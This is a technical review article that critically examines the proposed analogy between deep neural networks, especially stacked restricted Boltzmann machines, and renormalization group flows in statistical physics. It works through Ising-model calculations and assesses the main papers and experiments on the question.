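# Is deep learning a renormalization group flow? Critiques of the analogy

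## What a renormalization group flow is, and why deep networks were compared to one

The renormalization group (RG) is a method in physics for deriving a large-scale description of a system from its microscopic one. A physicist averages out the finest detail, rewrites the model in terms of what remains, and repeats the process. Leo Kadanoff proposed a version for magnets in 1966, and Kenneth Wilson built it into a general theory of phase transitions in the early 1970s.

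A deep neural network also processes its input in stages, with early layers typically responding to small, simple features and later layers to larger, more abstract ones. Bény (2013), in *Deep learning and the renormalization group*, was among the first to compare deep learning to RG. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, claimed a mathematical correspondence. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, then tested the idea numerically. Whether the comparison holds depends on what an RG flow requires, which a simple model of a magnet can illustrate.

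### The Ising model

The Ising model consists of spins on a lattice, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins favour alignment. An energy function, the Hamiltonian, expresses this preference:

H = −J Σ vᵢvⱼ

The sum runs over pairs of neighbours, and the coupling J sets the strength of the preference. A configuration with energy H has probability e^(−H)/Z, so lower-energy configurations are more probable. Z, the partition function, is the sum of e^(−H) over all configurations. In this notation J includes a division by temperature, so a small J means a hot magnet. A fuller Hamiltonian adds couplings for an external magnetic field, for spins further apart, or for groups of three and four spins.

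Spins on a two-dimensional square lattice change from ordered to disordered at a critical temperature of about 2.269, in units where the interaction strength is 1. Most spins align below this temperature, while above it thermal noise disrupts the alignment and the magnetization averages to zero. At the critical temperature, aligned patches of every size appear, and the correlation length (roughly, the distance over which one spin carries information about another) becomes infinite.

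### One RG step, with numbers

*Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* (Efrati, Wang and colleagues, 2013) divides an RG step into three stages. The physicist first introduces new spins, fewer and further apart than the old ones, and ties each to a group of old spins. In Kadanoff's picture, each 2 × 2 block gets one new spin that summarizes it. The physicist then sums over all configurations of the old spins, which leaves a Hamiltonian for the new spins alone. Finally, the physicist rescales lengths so that the wider spacing counts as one unit, and reads off the new couplings. The result is a rule K′ = R(K) that turns the old couplings K into new couplings K′. Repeating the rule traces a path through the space of possible couplings, and this path is the RG flow.

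For a one-dimensional chain of spins the calculation is exact and short. Holovatch (2018), in *Introduction to renormalization*, uses "decimation", which removes every other spin. Take one such spin s, with neighbours a and b. It contributes a factor e^(Js(a+b)) to the probability. Adding the cases s = +1 and s = −1 gives 2 cosh 2J if a and b agree, and 2 if they disagree. So the vanished spin leaves behind a preference for its two neighbours to align, exactly as if a direct coupling J′ joined them. Matching the ratio of the two weights gives e^(2J′) = cosh 2J, which is the same as

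tanh J′ = (tanh J)²

There is an intuitive reason for the square. In this chain tanh J is the correlation between adjacent spins, and (tanh J)² is the correlation between spins two sites apart. Decimation makes second neighbours into first neighbours without altering how strongly they correlate. Starting from J = 1, the rule gives:

| Steps | Spacing, in original sites | Coupling J | Neighbour correlation, tanh J | Correlation length, in current spacings |
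|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

The correlation length halves at each step only because the unit of length doubles. It stays at 3.67 when measured in original sites. Meanwhile, the coupling shrinks toward J = 0, where the spins are independent. This is a fixed point, meaning that a further step leaves the couplings unchanged. The chain has a second fixed point at J = ∞, where the spins are perfectly aligned, but any finite J moves away from it.

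The calculation is harder in two dimensions because each exact step adds couplings that the Hamiltonian did not have before. Efrati and colleagues stress that practical schemes must therefore truncate the list of couplings. The two-dimensional flow has a fixed point at finite coupling, which corresponds to the critical temperature. Holovatch explains this correspondence by noting that a step that widens the spacing by a factor b divides the correlation length by b, so the correlation length can stay unchanged only if it is zero or infinite.

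### RG-relevant and RG-irrelevant couplings

Near a fixed point, doubling the lattice spacing multiplies a small deviation by 2^(d−Δ), where d is the dimension of the lattice and Δ is the scaling dimension, which sets how fast the correlation of a quantity falls with distance at the critical temperature. In the two-dimensional Ising model, the energy has Δ = 1, so a small departure from the critical temperature doubles at each step. The spin has Δ = 1/8, so a weak magnetic field grows by a factor of about 3.7. Physicists call couplings that grow in this way relevant, and couplings that shrink, which have Δ above d, irrelevant.

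Wilson realized that almost all couplings are irrelevant, which is why certain magnets and simple fluids obey the same laws near their critical points despite being very different at the atomic level. RG-relevance is a property of the flow and doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, so it differs from task-relevance, which a feature has if it helps a network predict a label.

### Four requirements

RG is a family of techniques, and physicists disagree little about what its members share. Four features matter for the comparison with networks.

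RG needs a notion of scale from the start, to determine which spins are neighbours and which variations count as fine detail. On a lattice, distance determines both, but the hidden units of a fully connected network have no positions. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, a proposal to use RG ideas to examine the insides of networks, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) list several candidate scales, including context length and noise level, and treat the right choice as still to be discovered. Choosing a scale may not be enough, however. According to *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025), the usual scaling dimension is ill-defined because network models are non-local and have discrete spectra.

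A step must also preserve large-scale behaviour. *Towards quantifying information flows* (Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson, 2021) makes this precise by requiring that the partition function stay the same and that any quantity depending only on the surviving spins have the same average before and after the step. Averages of the removed spins can't be computed from the coarse model, because it no longer contains the necessary information. Shrinking a description is therefore not enough, since deleting three quarters of an image's pixels at random and filling the gaps with noise would also shrink it.

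The third requirement is that one rule applies repeatedly to the same kind of object. In the scheme Efrati and colleagues describe, the new spins differ from the old ones only in their wider spacing, so the same rule can be applied to the new Hamiltonian and steps can be composed. Removing every other spin twice is the same as keeping every fourth spin once, and two steps accordingly give tanh J″ = (tanh J)⁴. Transformations that combine in this way form a semigroup. The "group" in the method's name is a misnomer, as Bény and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) both point out, because a group needs inverses and the discarded spins can't be recovered from those that remain.

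Even textbook procedures can violate this requirement. The average of four Ising spins can take five values, from −1 to +1 in steps of one half, so it is not an Ising spin. *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce* calls this a defect of block averaging that decimation and majority votes over odd-sized blocks avoid. The problem is worse in a network whose layers differ in width, weights and type of unit.

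Finally, the couplings must change predictably. For the chain, J is enough to compute its value after ten steps, without looking at any configurations. For two-dimensional lattices, de Mello Koch and colleagues use the rough rule that the temperature doubles with each step. The rule cannot hold at the critical temperature, which an exact flow leaves unchanged, but it gives a number to check against a network.

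### Restricted Boltzmann machines

Most of the work on the comparison concerns one type of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). It has a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and no connections exist within a layer. Like the Ising model, an RBM has an energy function:

E = −Σ vᵢWᵢⱼhⱼ − Σ cᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ

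The weights W couple the two layers, and the biases b and c push individual units up or down. (Mehta and Schwab write the energy without the minus signs, but this makes no substantive difference because the parameters can take either sign.) A joint configuration has probability e^(−E) divided by a normalizing sum. Summing over the hidden units gives the probability p(v) that the machine assigns to a visible pattern.

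Training adjusts the weights and biases to make p(v) resemble the data distribution q(v). It aims to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)], which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The training algorithm strengthens a weight when the visible and hidden units it connects agree more often in the data than in the model's own samples, and weakens it when they agree less often. Exact averages over the model are infeasible to compute, since 100 visible units alone have 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, so in practice researchers use contrastive divergence. They compute hidden units from real data, reconstruct the visible units from those, compute the hidden units again, and treat the reconstructions as the model's samples. This method works well, although de Mello Koch and colleagues note that it does not follow the gradient of any function.

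A deep network can be built by stacking RBMs. After the first RBM is trained, its hidden activities become the visible data for the second, and the process repeats for each further layer. One of the stacks that de Mello Koch and colleagues trained has layers of 1024, 256 and 64 units. Each layer has a quarter as many units as the one before, which imitates replacing each 2 × 2 block with a single unit.

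De Mello Koch and colleagues use an ordinary feedforward classifier to estimate the temperature of a spin lattice. It takes a lattice of 100 spins, passes it through 80 hidden units and returns a probability for each of 60 possible temperatures. Unlike an RBM, it has no energy function shared by its layers and does not model the lattices themselves. It is trained only to predict the correct temperature, using labelled examples. Classifiers and their relatives account for most of what people now call deep learning, so a theorem about RBMs does not automatically apply to most of the field. Mehta and Schwab consider only learning without labels, and they note that in classification the task determines what is relevant.

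### Why the comparison attracted people

Bény compared depth in a network to scale in physics. RG yields a hierarchy of Hamiltonians, each describing the system more coarsely than the last. A deep network might encode an image in a similar way, with edges at the bottom, arrangements of edges above them, and a few variables at the top for what the whole picture represents. Bény also adapted a numerical technique for quantum systems, the multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz, into a learning algorithm that builds a probability distribution scale by scale. But Bény conceded that RG normally starts from a local Hamiltonian, in which only nearby sites interact, and that the distribution of natural images probably does not come from one.

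Mehta and Schwab started from the unanswered question of why a network with many layers outperforms a shallow one with a similar number of parameters. RG suggested that each layer suppresses irrelevant features and passes on the relevant ones. Kadanoff's variational RG, an approximate scheme, is also formally similar to an RBM, since both couple hidden spins to the physical ones through adjustable parameters. De Mello Koch and colleagues add that if a theory could be used to classify a network's weights as relevant or irrelevant, as RG is used to classify couplings, engineers might set the irrelevant ones to zero and train more efficiently.

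### Three claims of rising strength

The literature mixes claims that need very different evidence. The weakest is that deep networks coarse-grain, meaning they replace many fine variables with fewer summary variables. De Mello Koch and colleagues call this "almost certainly true" because networks have more inputs than outputs. But the claim is nearly uninformative because, as Erdmenger and colleagues observe, the formal resemblance to RG holds for any hierarchical probabilistic model, whatever it has learned.

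A more interesting claim is that networks coarse-grain in an RG-like way, meeting at least some of the four requirements. Mehta and Schwab end their abstract by suggesting that deep learning "may be employing a generalized RG-like scheme", although they also announce an exact mapping between variational RG and networks built from RBMs. Greenspan and colleagues are more careful and expressly disclaim any semigroup structure in networks. The claim that networks coarse-grain in an RG-like way can be tested by measurement, but measurements have been slow to come. In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) complain that existing treatments, including recent ones of the transformer networks behind language models, "remain qualitative and metaphorical".

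The strongest claim is that deep learning and RG are the same procedure. Mehta and Schwab refer to a "one-to-one mapping" in their main text, which de Mello Koch and colleagues read as a claim of identity, not analogy. Gong and Xia (2022), in *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*, conclude that training a network "is equivalent to RG". They prove that the coupling J of an optimally trained network's output tends to the RG fixed point of the one-dimensional Ising chain, J = 0. But reaching the same fixed point is weak evidence that the procedures are the same. A rule that halved J at every step would also end at J = 0, yet it would preserve none of the chain's correlations. Starting from J = 1, it would pass through 0.5 and 0.25, whereas RG passes through 0.66 and 0.35.

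Gong and Xia also identify RG with training, whereas Bény, like Mehta and Schwab, identifies it with moving from one layer to the next. Erdmenger and colleagues object specifically to identifying RG with training, because a learning algorithm keeps changing a network's couplings, while in an exact RG step the old couplings determine the new ones.

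## The "exact mapping" to restricted Boltzmann machines and what it proves

The claim that deep learning and RG are the same procedure is based largely on a calculation of about five lines, in which Mehta and Schwab relate an RBM to the variational RG that Kadanoff and colleagues developed in the 1970s. The algebra is correct, but people have since disagreed about how much it proves.

### Variational RG and the function T

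Variational RG ties a smaller number of hidden spins h to the physical spins v through a function T(v,h) with adjustable parameters. Summing over the physical spins, whose Hamiltonian is H(v), gives a Hamiltonian for the hidden ones:

e^(−H_RG(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

The choice of T determines the kind of coarse-graining. Suppose a hidden spin h should follow the majority of a block whose spins sum to S. A natural choice is T = λhS − ln(2 cosh λS). Then h almost always takes the sign of S when λ is large and hardly responds to the block when λ is small. De Mello Koch and colleagues call finding a good form for T the "tough step", which physicists take by intuition and, essentially, trial and error.

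After settling on a form, the physicist adjusts the parameters to bring the free energy of the hidden spins as close as possible to that of the physical spins. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the partition function. Mehta and Schwab count the step as exact when T satisfies the trace condition:

Σₕ e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v

Physicists call a sum over all configurations of a set of spins a "trace." The condition that Σₕ e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v guarantees equal free energies. Summing e^(−H_RG(h)) over h gives Σᵥ e^(−H(v)) Σₕ e^(T(v,h)), which then reduces to the original partition function, Σᵥ e^(−H(v)).

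According to Efrati, Kadanoff and colleagues, the variational method gave reasonably accurate results in two or more dimensions. It fell out of use at the end of the 1970s, partly because researchers turned to quantum problems.

### The mapping, line by line

Let H(v) be the Hamiltonian behind the training data, so that the data distribution is q(v) = e^(−H(v))/Z. Mehta and Schwab connect H to the RBM's energy E(v,h), whose normalizing sum is Z_RBM, by setting

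T(v,h) = −E(v,h) + H(v)

Putting this T into the equation for the hidden spins makes the data Hamiltonian cancel:

e^(−H_RG(h)) = Σᵥ e^(−E(v,h))

The right-hand side is Z_RBM times p(h), the probability that the RBM assigns to the hidden pattern h. The RBM's own Hamiltonian for its hidden units, H_RBM(h), satisfies p(h) = e^(−H_RBM(h))/Z_RBM by definition. Therefore

H_RG(h) = H_RBM(h)

This is the central result: the hidden units of the RBM have the same Hamiltonian as the coarse-grained spins of the corresponding RG step.

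The equality holds for an RBM with random weights as well as for a trained one, because the derivation doesn't refer to training and T absorbs any difference between E and H. In Kadanoff's scheme, the physicist chooses T and computes the hidden Hamiltonian from it, whereas Mehta and Schwab start from the RBM's hidden Hamiltonian and work back to the T that would have produced it.

Training matters only for the trace condition. With this T, the sum Σₕ e^T equals e^(H(v) − H_RBM(v)), where H_RBM(v) is the Hamiltonian that the RBM implies for its visible units. The sum is 1 for every v only if the two Hamiltonians agree, which means the RBM reproduces the data distribution perfectly and the KL divergence is zero. In that case e^T is p(h|v), the probability of a hidden pattern given a visible one. The trace condition is the more informative half of the mapping because it links perfect learning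 to an exact RG step. But perfect learning is rare. Mehta and Schwab note that an RBM with N visible units cannot match every distribution exactly if it has fewer than 2^N hidden units.

Imperfect learning also weakens the link between successive layers of a stack. H_RBM(h) describes the hidden patterns that the first RBM would generate by itself, but the second RBM trains on the hidden patterns that real data produce. These two distributions are certain to match only if the first RBM has learned its data perfectly.

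### Free energy and KL divergence

Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that variational RG and RBM training use "distinct variational approximation schemes": the first minimizes a free-energy difference and the second a KL divergence. A short calculation makes the difference precise. Write g(v) for the sum Σₕ e^(T(v,h)), which the trace condition requires to be 1 everywhere, and ⟨ ⟩ for an average over the data. Then

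free energy of hidden spins − free energy of physical spins = −ln⟨g⟩

KL divergence = ln⟨g⟩ − ⟨ln g⟩

Matching the free energies doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence, or vice versa, because the free-energy difference depends only on the average of g, while the KL divergence depends only on how g varies between configurations. For example, suppose a single visible spin points up half the time. If g is 1.5 for up and 0.5 for down, its average is 1 and the free energies match exactly, but the model makes the spin point up 75% of the time and the KL divergence is 0.14. If g is 3 in both cases, the model reproduces the distribution perfectly and the KL divergence is zero, but the free energies differ by ln 3, or about 1.1.

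### A network with its weights set by hand

To illustrate the mapping, Mehta and Schwab build a network for the one-dimensional Ising chain. Each hidden spin stands in for one of every two visible spins and couples to that spin's neighbours with strength J. The hidden spins and the visible spins they couple to form a chain just like the original. Summing over the visible layer amounts to decimation and leaves the hidden spins with the coupling J′ from the usual recursion. Further layers repeat the construction, with weights J′, J″ and so on.

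Mehta and Schwab point out that this network "requires no calculations to construct". By the same token, it is no evidence about learning, because they took the weights from an RG solution that was already known. (Their evidence about trained networks comes from a separate experiment on the two-dimensional Ising model.)

They also concede that the network contains no information about the half of the visible spins that don't couple to the hidden layer. In the real chain at J = 1, a spin between two upward neighbours points up about 98% of the time, but in the network it points up half the time. The network is therefore a poor model of its visible data, and T = −E + H violates the trace condition, even though the hidden spins have exactly the Hamiltonian that decimation produces. Decimation does satisfy the condition with a different T, which forces each hidden spin to copy a visible spin.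 So a network can perform an exact RG step without having learned its data distribution.

### The dispute with Lin and Tegmark

Mehta and Schwab state that the free energies match if and only if the trace condition holds. Lin and Tegmark (2016) showed in an appendix to *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that this claim is false. If it were true, any RG step that preserved the partition function would also reproduce the data distribution.

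They take variables x with Hamiltonian H(x), add a second set x′ of the same kind, and give the pair the energy

H(x,x′) = H(x) + H(x′) + K(x) + ln Z̃

Here K is any function that is not constant, and Z̃ is the sum of e^(−H(x)−K(x)) over all x. Summing over both x and x′ gives the original partition function Z, because the sum over x cancels Z̃ and the sum over x′ equals Z. But x now has probability e^(−H(x)−K(x))/Z̃, which differs from the original e^(−H(x))/Z. The single spin with g equal to 1.5 and 0.5 is a small example of this.

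Lin and Tegmark add that the construction still works if H depends on an external parameter such as a magnetic field. The partition functions then agree at every value of the field, and so do their derivatives, which physicists use to compute the magnetization. A scheme can therefore give the right macroscopic quantities but the wrong microscopic distribution.

Schwab and Mehta's *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* (2016) replied to an early draft of that paper. They agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough and said they had never claimed otherwise. Kadanoff and two coauthors had already warned in 1976 that a good approximation to the free energy might have inaccurate derivatives. Schwab and Mehta explained that their mapping relies on the stronger trace condition and that the "if and only if" was a typo. The counterexample violates this condition because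 K, and therefore the sum over x′, varies with x.

They are right about the counterexample, but their reply makes the mapping depend entirely on the trace condition. In the revised appendix, Lin and Tegmark call the name "variational RG" confusing for a procedure that requires this condition, because the variational step still minimizes the mismatch in partition functions, not the violation of the trace condition. Their more damaging objection is that the condition is too easy to satisfy. If two systems don't interact, T depends only on h, and a suitable additive constant makes Σₕ e^T equal 1 for every v. They write that one could then claim that "a cat in a thermal bath is a renormalized dog".

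Lin and Tegmark also argue that RG is more like supervised learning than unsupervised learning. The 2017 version of their paper, which adds David Rolnick as a third author, omits the appendix. This doesn't affect the point about non-interacting systems, which can be checked in one line.

### Hidden spins that carry no information

The cat and the dog have a simple equivalent in spins. Take any magnet, add M hidden spins, and set T = −M ln 2. The hidden spins have 2^M configurations, and each contributes e^T = 2^(−M), so the trace condition holds for every v. The hidden Hamiltonian follows from

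e^(−H_RG(h)) = 2^(−M) Z

This is the same for every h, and summing it over h gives Z, so the step preserves the free energy. But the M hidden spins are independent, and each is equally likely to be up or down. With four hidden spins, for example, each pattern has probability 1/16 whether the magnet is fully aligned or completely disordered.

The corresponding network has energy E = H + M ln 2. It reproduces the visible distribution perfectly, with zero KL divergence, and it satisfies every equation in the mapping. Its hidden layer is useless all the same. (It is generally not an RBM, because the Ising Hamiltonian couples visible spins to each other, but Mehta and Schwab extend their result to Boltzmann machines of any kind.)

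The majority rule T = λhS − ln(2 cosh λS) shows the same problem in a more realistic setting. It satisfies the trace condition at every λ, from λ = 0, where h is a coin flip, to very large λ, where h follows the block's majority. The free-energy difference is therefore always zero and gives no reason to prefer one λ to another. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, note that any normalized rule for drawing hidden spins from visible ones preserves the free energy exactly. They argue that an RG step is useful because the new Hamiltonian contains only short-range interactions among a few spins, so the physicist can drop the remaining terms with little error and repeat the step. The trace condition doesn't require the new interactions to be short-range or to involve only a few spins.

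De Mello Koch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They reduce Mehta and Schwab's argument to a match between two equations, one for the distribution of the visible spins and one for the distribution of the hidden spins. The match would prove equivalence only if these two marginal distributions determined the joint distribution, and they do not. Multiplying the marginals together gives

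A(v,h) = ρ(v) ρ̃(h)

which satisfies both equations but has no correlation between visible and hidden spins, since ⟨vⱼh_b⟩ = ⟨vⱼ⟩⟨h_b⟩ for every pair. Two spins are enough to see why. If a visible and a hidden spin each point up half the time, they might always agree, always disagree, or be independent. In the product distribution the hidden spins can have exactly the right coarse-grained Hamiltonian, yet a particular hidden pattern says nothing about the visible pattern that accompanies it.

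Mehta and Schwab define T as −E + H, so e^(T−H) and e^(−E) are the same function. A defender of the mapping could therefore answer that it equates the joint distributions and not only the marginals. But this equality follows from the definition, which also works for the product distribution if E = −ln A. The equality cannot show whether a trained network ties each hidden unit to a local block of spins, as Kadanoff's scheme does. De Mello Koch and colleagues conclude that the argument shows only that aspects of RBM learning are consistent with the structure of RG. They still find it "compelling" enough to look for RG-like correlations between visible and hidden units in trained networks.

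### Does the mapping depend on special models?

One objection is that most of deep learning does not use RBMs. Mehta and Schwab partly answer it by saying that their correspondence does not rely on the explicit form of E and so "holds for any Boltzmann Machine". The derivation supports this because it never uses the absence of connections within a layer. In fact, any joint distribution without zero probabilities can play the role of the RBM, with E = −ln p(v,h). But this generality makes the mapping less informative about any particular network. Because it applies equally to a trained RBM and to a set of coin flips, it cannot explain why the trained RBM works.

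A narrower version of the objection still holds. The derivation needs a joint distribution over visible and hidden variables, and an ordinary deterministic classifier does not define one. Its hidden activities are a function of the input, h = f(v). One could supply the missing distribution by taking q(v) from the data and setting e^T to 1 when h = f(v) and to 0 otherwise. The trace condition would then hold for every possible f, because each input produces exactly one hidden pattern. It would hold even for an f that copies the top-left pixel of an image and ignores the rest.

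### A trained RBM that keeps the noise

Koch-Janusz and Ringel tested whether an RBM trained in the standard way keeps what an RG step should keep. They used the dimer model, in which links called dimers cover a lattice so that every site belongs to exactly one dimer. Its large-scale behaviour depends on combinations of dimers that act like local electric fields. To this model they added pairs of spins that strongly favour alignment with each other but interact with nothing else. These pairs are therefore short-range noise that an RG step should discard.

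With only a few hidden units, an RBM trained by contrastive divergence coupled to individual spin pairs and missed the dimers. This fits the training objective, because treating two perfectly aligned spins as independent adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the KL divergence, and a single hidden unit can remove this error. But the result would fail as an RG step, because it would discard the entire dimer model and leave a collection of unrelated spin pairs. When the RBM had more hidden units than it needed to cover all the pairs, the extra units did learn dimer patterns, but these resembled the "columnar" arrangements, whose electric field averages to zero, more than the "staggered" ones that matter for RG.

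Koch-Janusz and Ringel say that their arguments and this experiment disprove Mehta and Schwab's "very general claims". The algebra still holds, because the two hidden Hamiltonians are equal for every RBM, including this one. But the experiment does refute the inference that training an RBM to model its data generally amounts to performing RG. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also partly disagree with Lin and Tegmark. They argue that a network is not fully specified without its cost function, and that an RBM trained to maximize the information its hidden units carry about distant parts of the system does find the variables RG needs.

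## Whether network layers act like repeated renormalization steps

RG applies the same rule at every step, so its steps form a semigroup and the couplings after one step determine those after the next. An ordinary network has no such rule, because training gives each layer its own weights, and nobody can work out the third layer's weights from those of the first two. The layers often differ in width as well. In a stack of 1024, 256 and 64 units, the first layer's map takes 1024 inputs, so it can't be applied again to its own 256 outputs.

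Layers with different weights could still form an RG flow if some rule connected them. In the network that Mehta and Schwab built by hand for the Ising chain, for example, the decimation formula gives each layer's weights from those of the layer before. Some formulations of RG also have weaker requirements. Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Complexity for Gaussian Fields*, writes an RG trajectory as a chain of maps, each with its own couplings and its own space of states, which looks much more like a deep network. But the couplings at one level of this chain don't determine those at the next, so it lacks the predictability that makes an RG flow useful. Xu also notes that a layer's parameters form a matrix, whereas an RG step usually has only a list of couplings.

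Repeated renormalization of a spin system applies the same map at each step and reduces the number of spins. Experimenters have used two constructions, each with only one of these properties. An RBM flow passes a pattern back and forth through one trained restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), which repeats a single map but does not reduce the number of spins. A stacked RBM has fewer spins at each successive layer, but its map changes from layer to layer.

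### Blocks in a trained stack

Mehta and Schwab provided the first evidence from a trained network. They trained a network with layers of 1600, 400, 100 and 25 units on 40 × 40 Ising lattices slightly above the critical temperature, then multiplied the weight matrices together to find which of the original spins influence each hidden unit. Each unit depended on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, as in Kadanoff's picture. The network had no built-in information about which spins were neighbours.

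Mehta and Schwab trained their network with a penalty on large weights, and they chose its strength to prevent every unit from coupling to every other. The penalty explains why each unit depends on few spins, but not why those spins are neighbors, so the result is evidence of local coarse-graining. It isn't evidence of an RG flow, because they did not measure any coupling of the hidden layers or check how it changed with depth.

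### The RBM flow and the critical temperature

De Mello Koch and colleagues trained an RBM with 100 visible and 81 hidden units on 1.2 million Ising lattices, 20,000 at each of 60 temperatures from 0 to 5.9. They ran RBM flows and used their classifier to estimate the temperature of the patterns the flows produced. As other groups had found earlier, the flows moved toward the critical temperature of 2.269, whereas an RG flow moves away from that temperature unless it starts exactly there.

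They also tested whether the patterns had the correlations of a critical magnet. In such a magnet, the spin has a scaling dimension of 1/8, and its correlation is only 29% weaker at distance 4 than at distance 1. The energy has a scaling dimension of 1, and its correlation falls by 94% over the same range. Spin correlations therefore test large-scale structure, while energy correlations test finer structure.

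The flow passed the first test, since the estimated spin dimension was slightly below 0.125 for patterns at temperature 2.2 and slightly above it at 2.3, as expected on either side of the critical point. The energy estimates did not converge, and their error bars were larger than the range of the graph. The small lattice does not explain this, because ordinary simulated lattices of the same size gave 1.02 ± 0.04. De Mello Koch and colleagues conclude that the RBM flow and RG are distinct but agree on the largest scales.

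The convergence can be explained without RG. The standard way to sample from an RBM is to pass patterns back and forth through it, drawing each unit at random from its conditional probability. After enough passes, the patterns no longer depend on the starting pattern and are samples from the learned distribution p(v). De Mello Koch and colleagues use average values instead of random draws, so their flow is not exactly this procedure, but its end point still depends on which patterns training has made probable. The flow of an RBM trained on photographs would also converge. It is interesting that a mixture of 60 temperatures leads to nearly critical patterns, but this result reflects what the RBM learned and involves no coarse-graining.

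### Local patches in a stacked RBM

For the second test, de Mello Koch and colleagues trained their 1024-256-64 stack on 30,000 lattices near the critical temperature. They computed the correlation ⟨vᵢhₐ⟩ between each hidden unit and every spin of the original lattice. In block-spin RG, a map of these correlations shows one bright patch around the block that the new spin summarizes, and the patch grows with each step. The stack produced similar bright patches.

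To compare the patches numerically, de Mello Koch and colleagues measured how the similarity of the correlations at two lattice sites depends on the distance between them. The measure fell roughly linearly with distance for both RG and the RBMs, by amounts of order 10⁻⁴. The RBM curves were shifted by a constant, which they could not explain. The match was clearer on a larger 48 × 48 lattice, but the curve rose slightly at the longest distances, which suggests that some hidden units respond to more than one patch.

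The study's own controls show how little this measure can distinguish. White noise gave no clear trend and fine checkerboards gave several peaks, but a checkerboard with squares half as wide as the lattice gave a curve similar to those of RG and the RBMs.

A further control would have been an untrained RBM. When the weights are small, a hidden unit is approximately a weighted sum of spins, and so

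⟨vᵢhₐ⟩ ≈ Σⱼ Wⱼₐ⟨vᵢvⱼ⟩

The map of correlations is therefore a version of the weights blurred by the magnet's own correlations. Near the critical temperature the blur is wide, so even random weights would produce some kind of patches. The blocks that Mehta and Schwab found are stronger evidence because they come directly from the weights.

### The temperature test

The third test is the only one that follows a coupling through several layers. De Mello Koch and colleagues trained a network with layers of 4096, 1024, 256 and 64 units at the critical temperature and estimated the temperature of each hidden layer's output. For inputs at temperatures of 2 and 2.269, the first hidden layer was near the critical temperature, the second was much hotter, and the third was about as hot as the second. For inputs at 2.7, the third layer was cooler than the second. Three steps of block averaging gave temperatures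 of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11.

They thought the block-averaging figures confirmed their doubling rule, and they treated the stack's failure to follow it as an important mismatch. But near the critical point, only the distance from the critical temperature doubles at each step, so a magnet that starts at temperature 2 should cool to about 1.7 and then 1.2. Far above the critical point, the temperature can grow by much more than a factor of two per step. In the one-dimensional chain, the temperature, 1/J, rises from 1.0 to 1.5, 2.9 and then 8.8.

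The block-averaging figures are also hard to reconcile with any version of the rule. De Mello Koch and colleagues give the input temperature as 2.7 in the text but as the critical temperature in a caption.

| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 2.3 | 4.8 | 11 |
| Temperature doubles, starting at 2.7 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Distance from critical doubles, starting at 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
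| Input exactly critical | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |

If the input temperature was 2.7, the first step lowered it, whereas RG should raise it. If the input was at the critical temperature, the first step correctly left it within a few hundredths of that value, but the second raised it to about 2.5 above critical.

The classifier used to measure temperature may be at fault. The only one the paper describes takes 100 spins and can't return a temperature above 5.9, so a different one must have produced the reading of 11. The described classifier also learned from lattices of +1s and −1s, so the smaller values that block averages can take might register as disorder and raise the temperature reading.

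Hidden layers pose a worse problem because the order of their units is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units of an RBM, along with their weights and biases, changes none of the probabilities it assigns to visible patterns. Nothing in training from random weights therefore favours placing units that respond to neighbouring patches next to each other. Even if a layer performed perfect block averaging, a classifier that treats neighbouring inputs as neighbouring spins could classify its output as disordered and hot. Sorting the units by the location of their patches before measuring the temperature would remove this problem.

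The test therefore doesn't establish that the stack departs from RG, but it doesn't support the idea that layers are RG steps either. The reported readings match RG less well in one respect than de Mello Koch and colleagues thought, because on a correct account of RG, inputs at temperature 2 should have cooled.

De Mello Koch and colleagues caution that results from one model can at best suggest avenues for further study, that they mainly compared a single layer with a single RG step, and that the temperature readings cast doubt on equating layers with RG steps. They also point out that the Ising critical point is unstable, so flows that start near it end in many different places and a network has no single correct endpoint to reach. They still call their results "encouraging" and recommend repeating the work on systems with a stable fixed point, such as models of forest fires. The evidence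 for local coarse-graining justifies some of this optimism, but the evidence for a flow doesn't.

### Two follow-ups with opposite results

The same group later made a much stronger claim, that a stacked network performs an RG flow, in *Why Unsupervised Deep Networks Generalize* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and de Mello Koch, 2021). They trained an RBM to reduce 80 × 80 Ising lattices to 40 × 40, then split its weight matrix into pairs of input and output patterns, each pair with a strength called a singular value. In the strongest pairs, the output pattern was the input pattern without its high-frequency components. RG does the same to a field whose parts barely interact, near the free-field fixed point. They found the same result in each layer of a three-layer stack and in networks trained on handwritten digits, flowers and clouds.

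Weights computed from the data on this principle usefully cut training times by a factor of 4 to 100 in the experiments, but the case for an RG flow is weaker. The training data came from magnets at temperature 4, where the correlation length is only about 1.1 lattice spacings, so there was little large-scale structure to preserve. The difficult part of RG, in which the discarded components alter the remaining couplings, is also negligible near the free-field fixed point. There, RG reduces to discarding high frequencies and rescaling, and many kinds of image compression also discard high frequencies.

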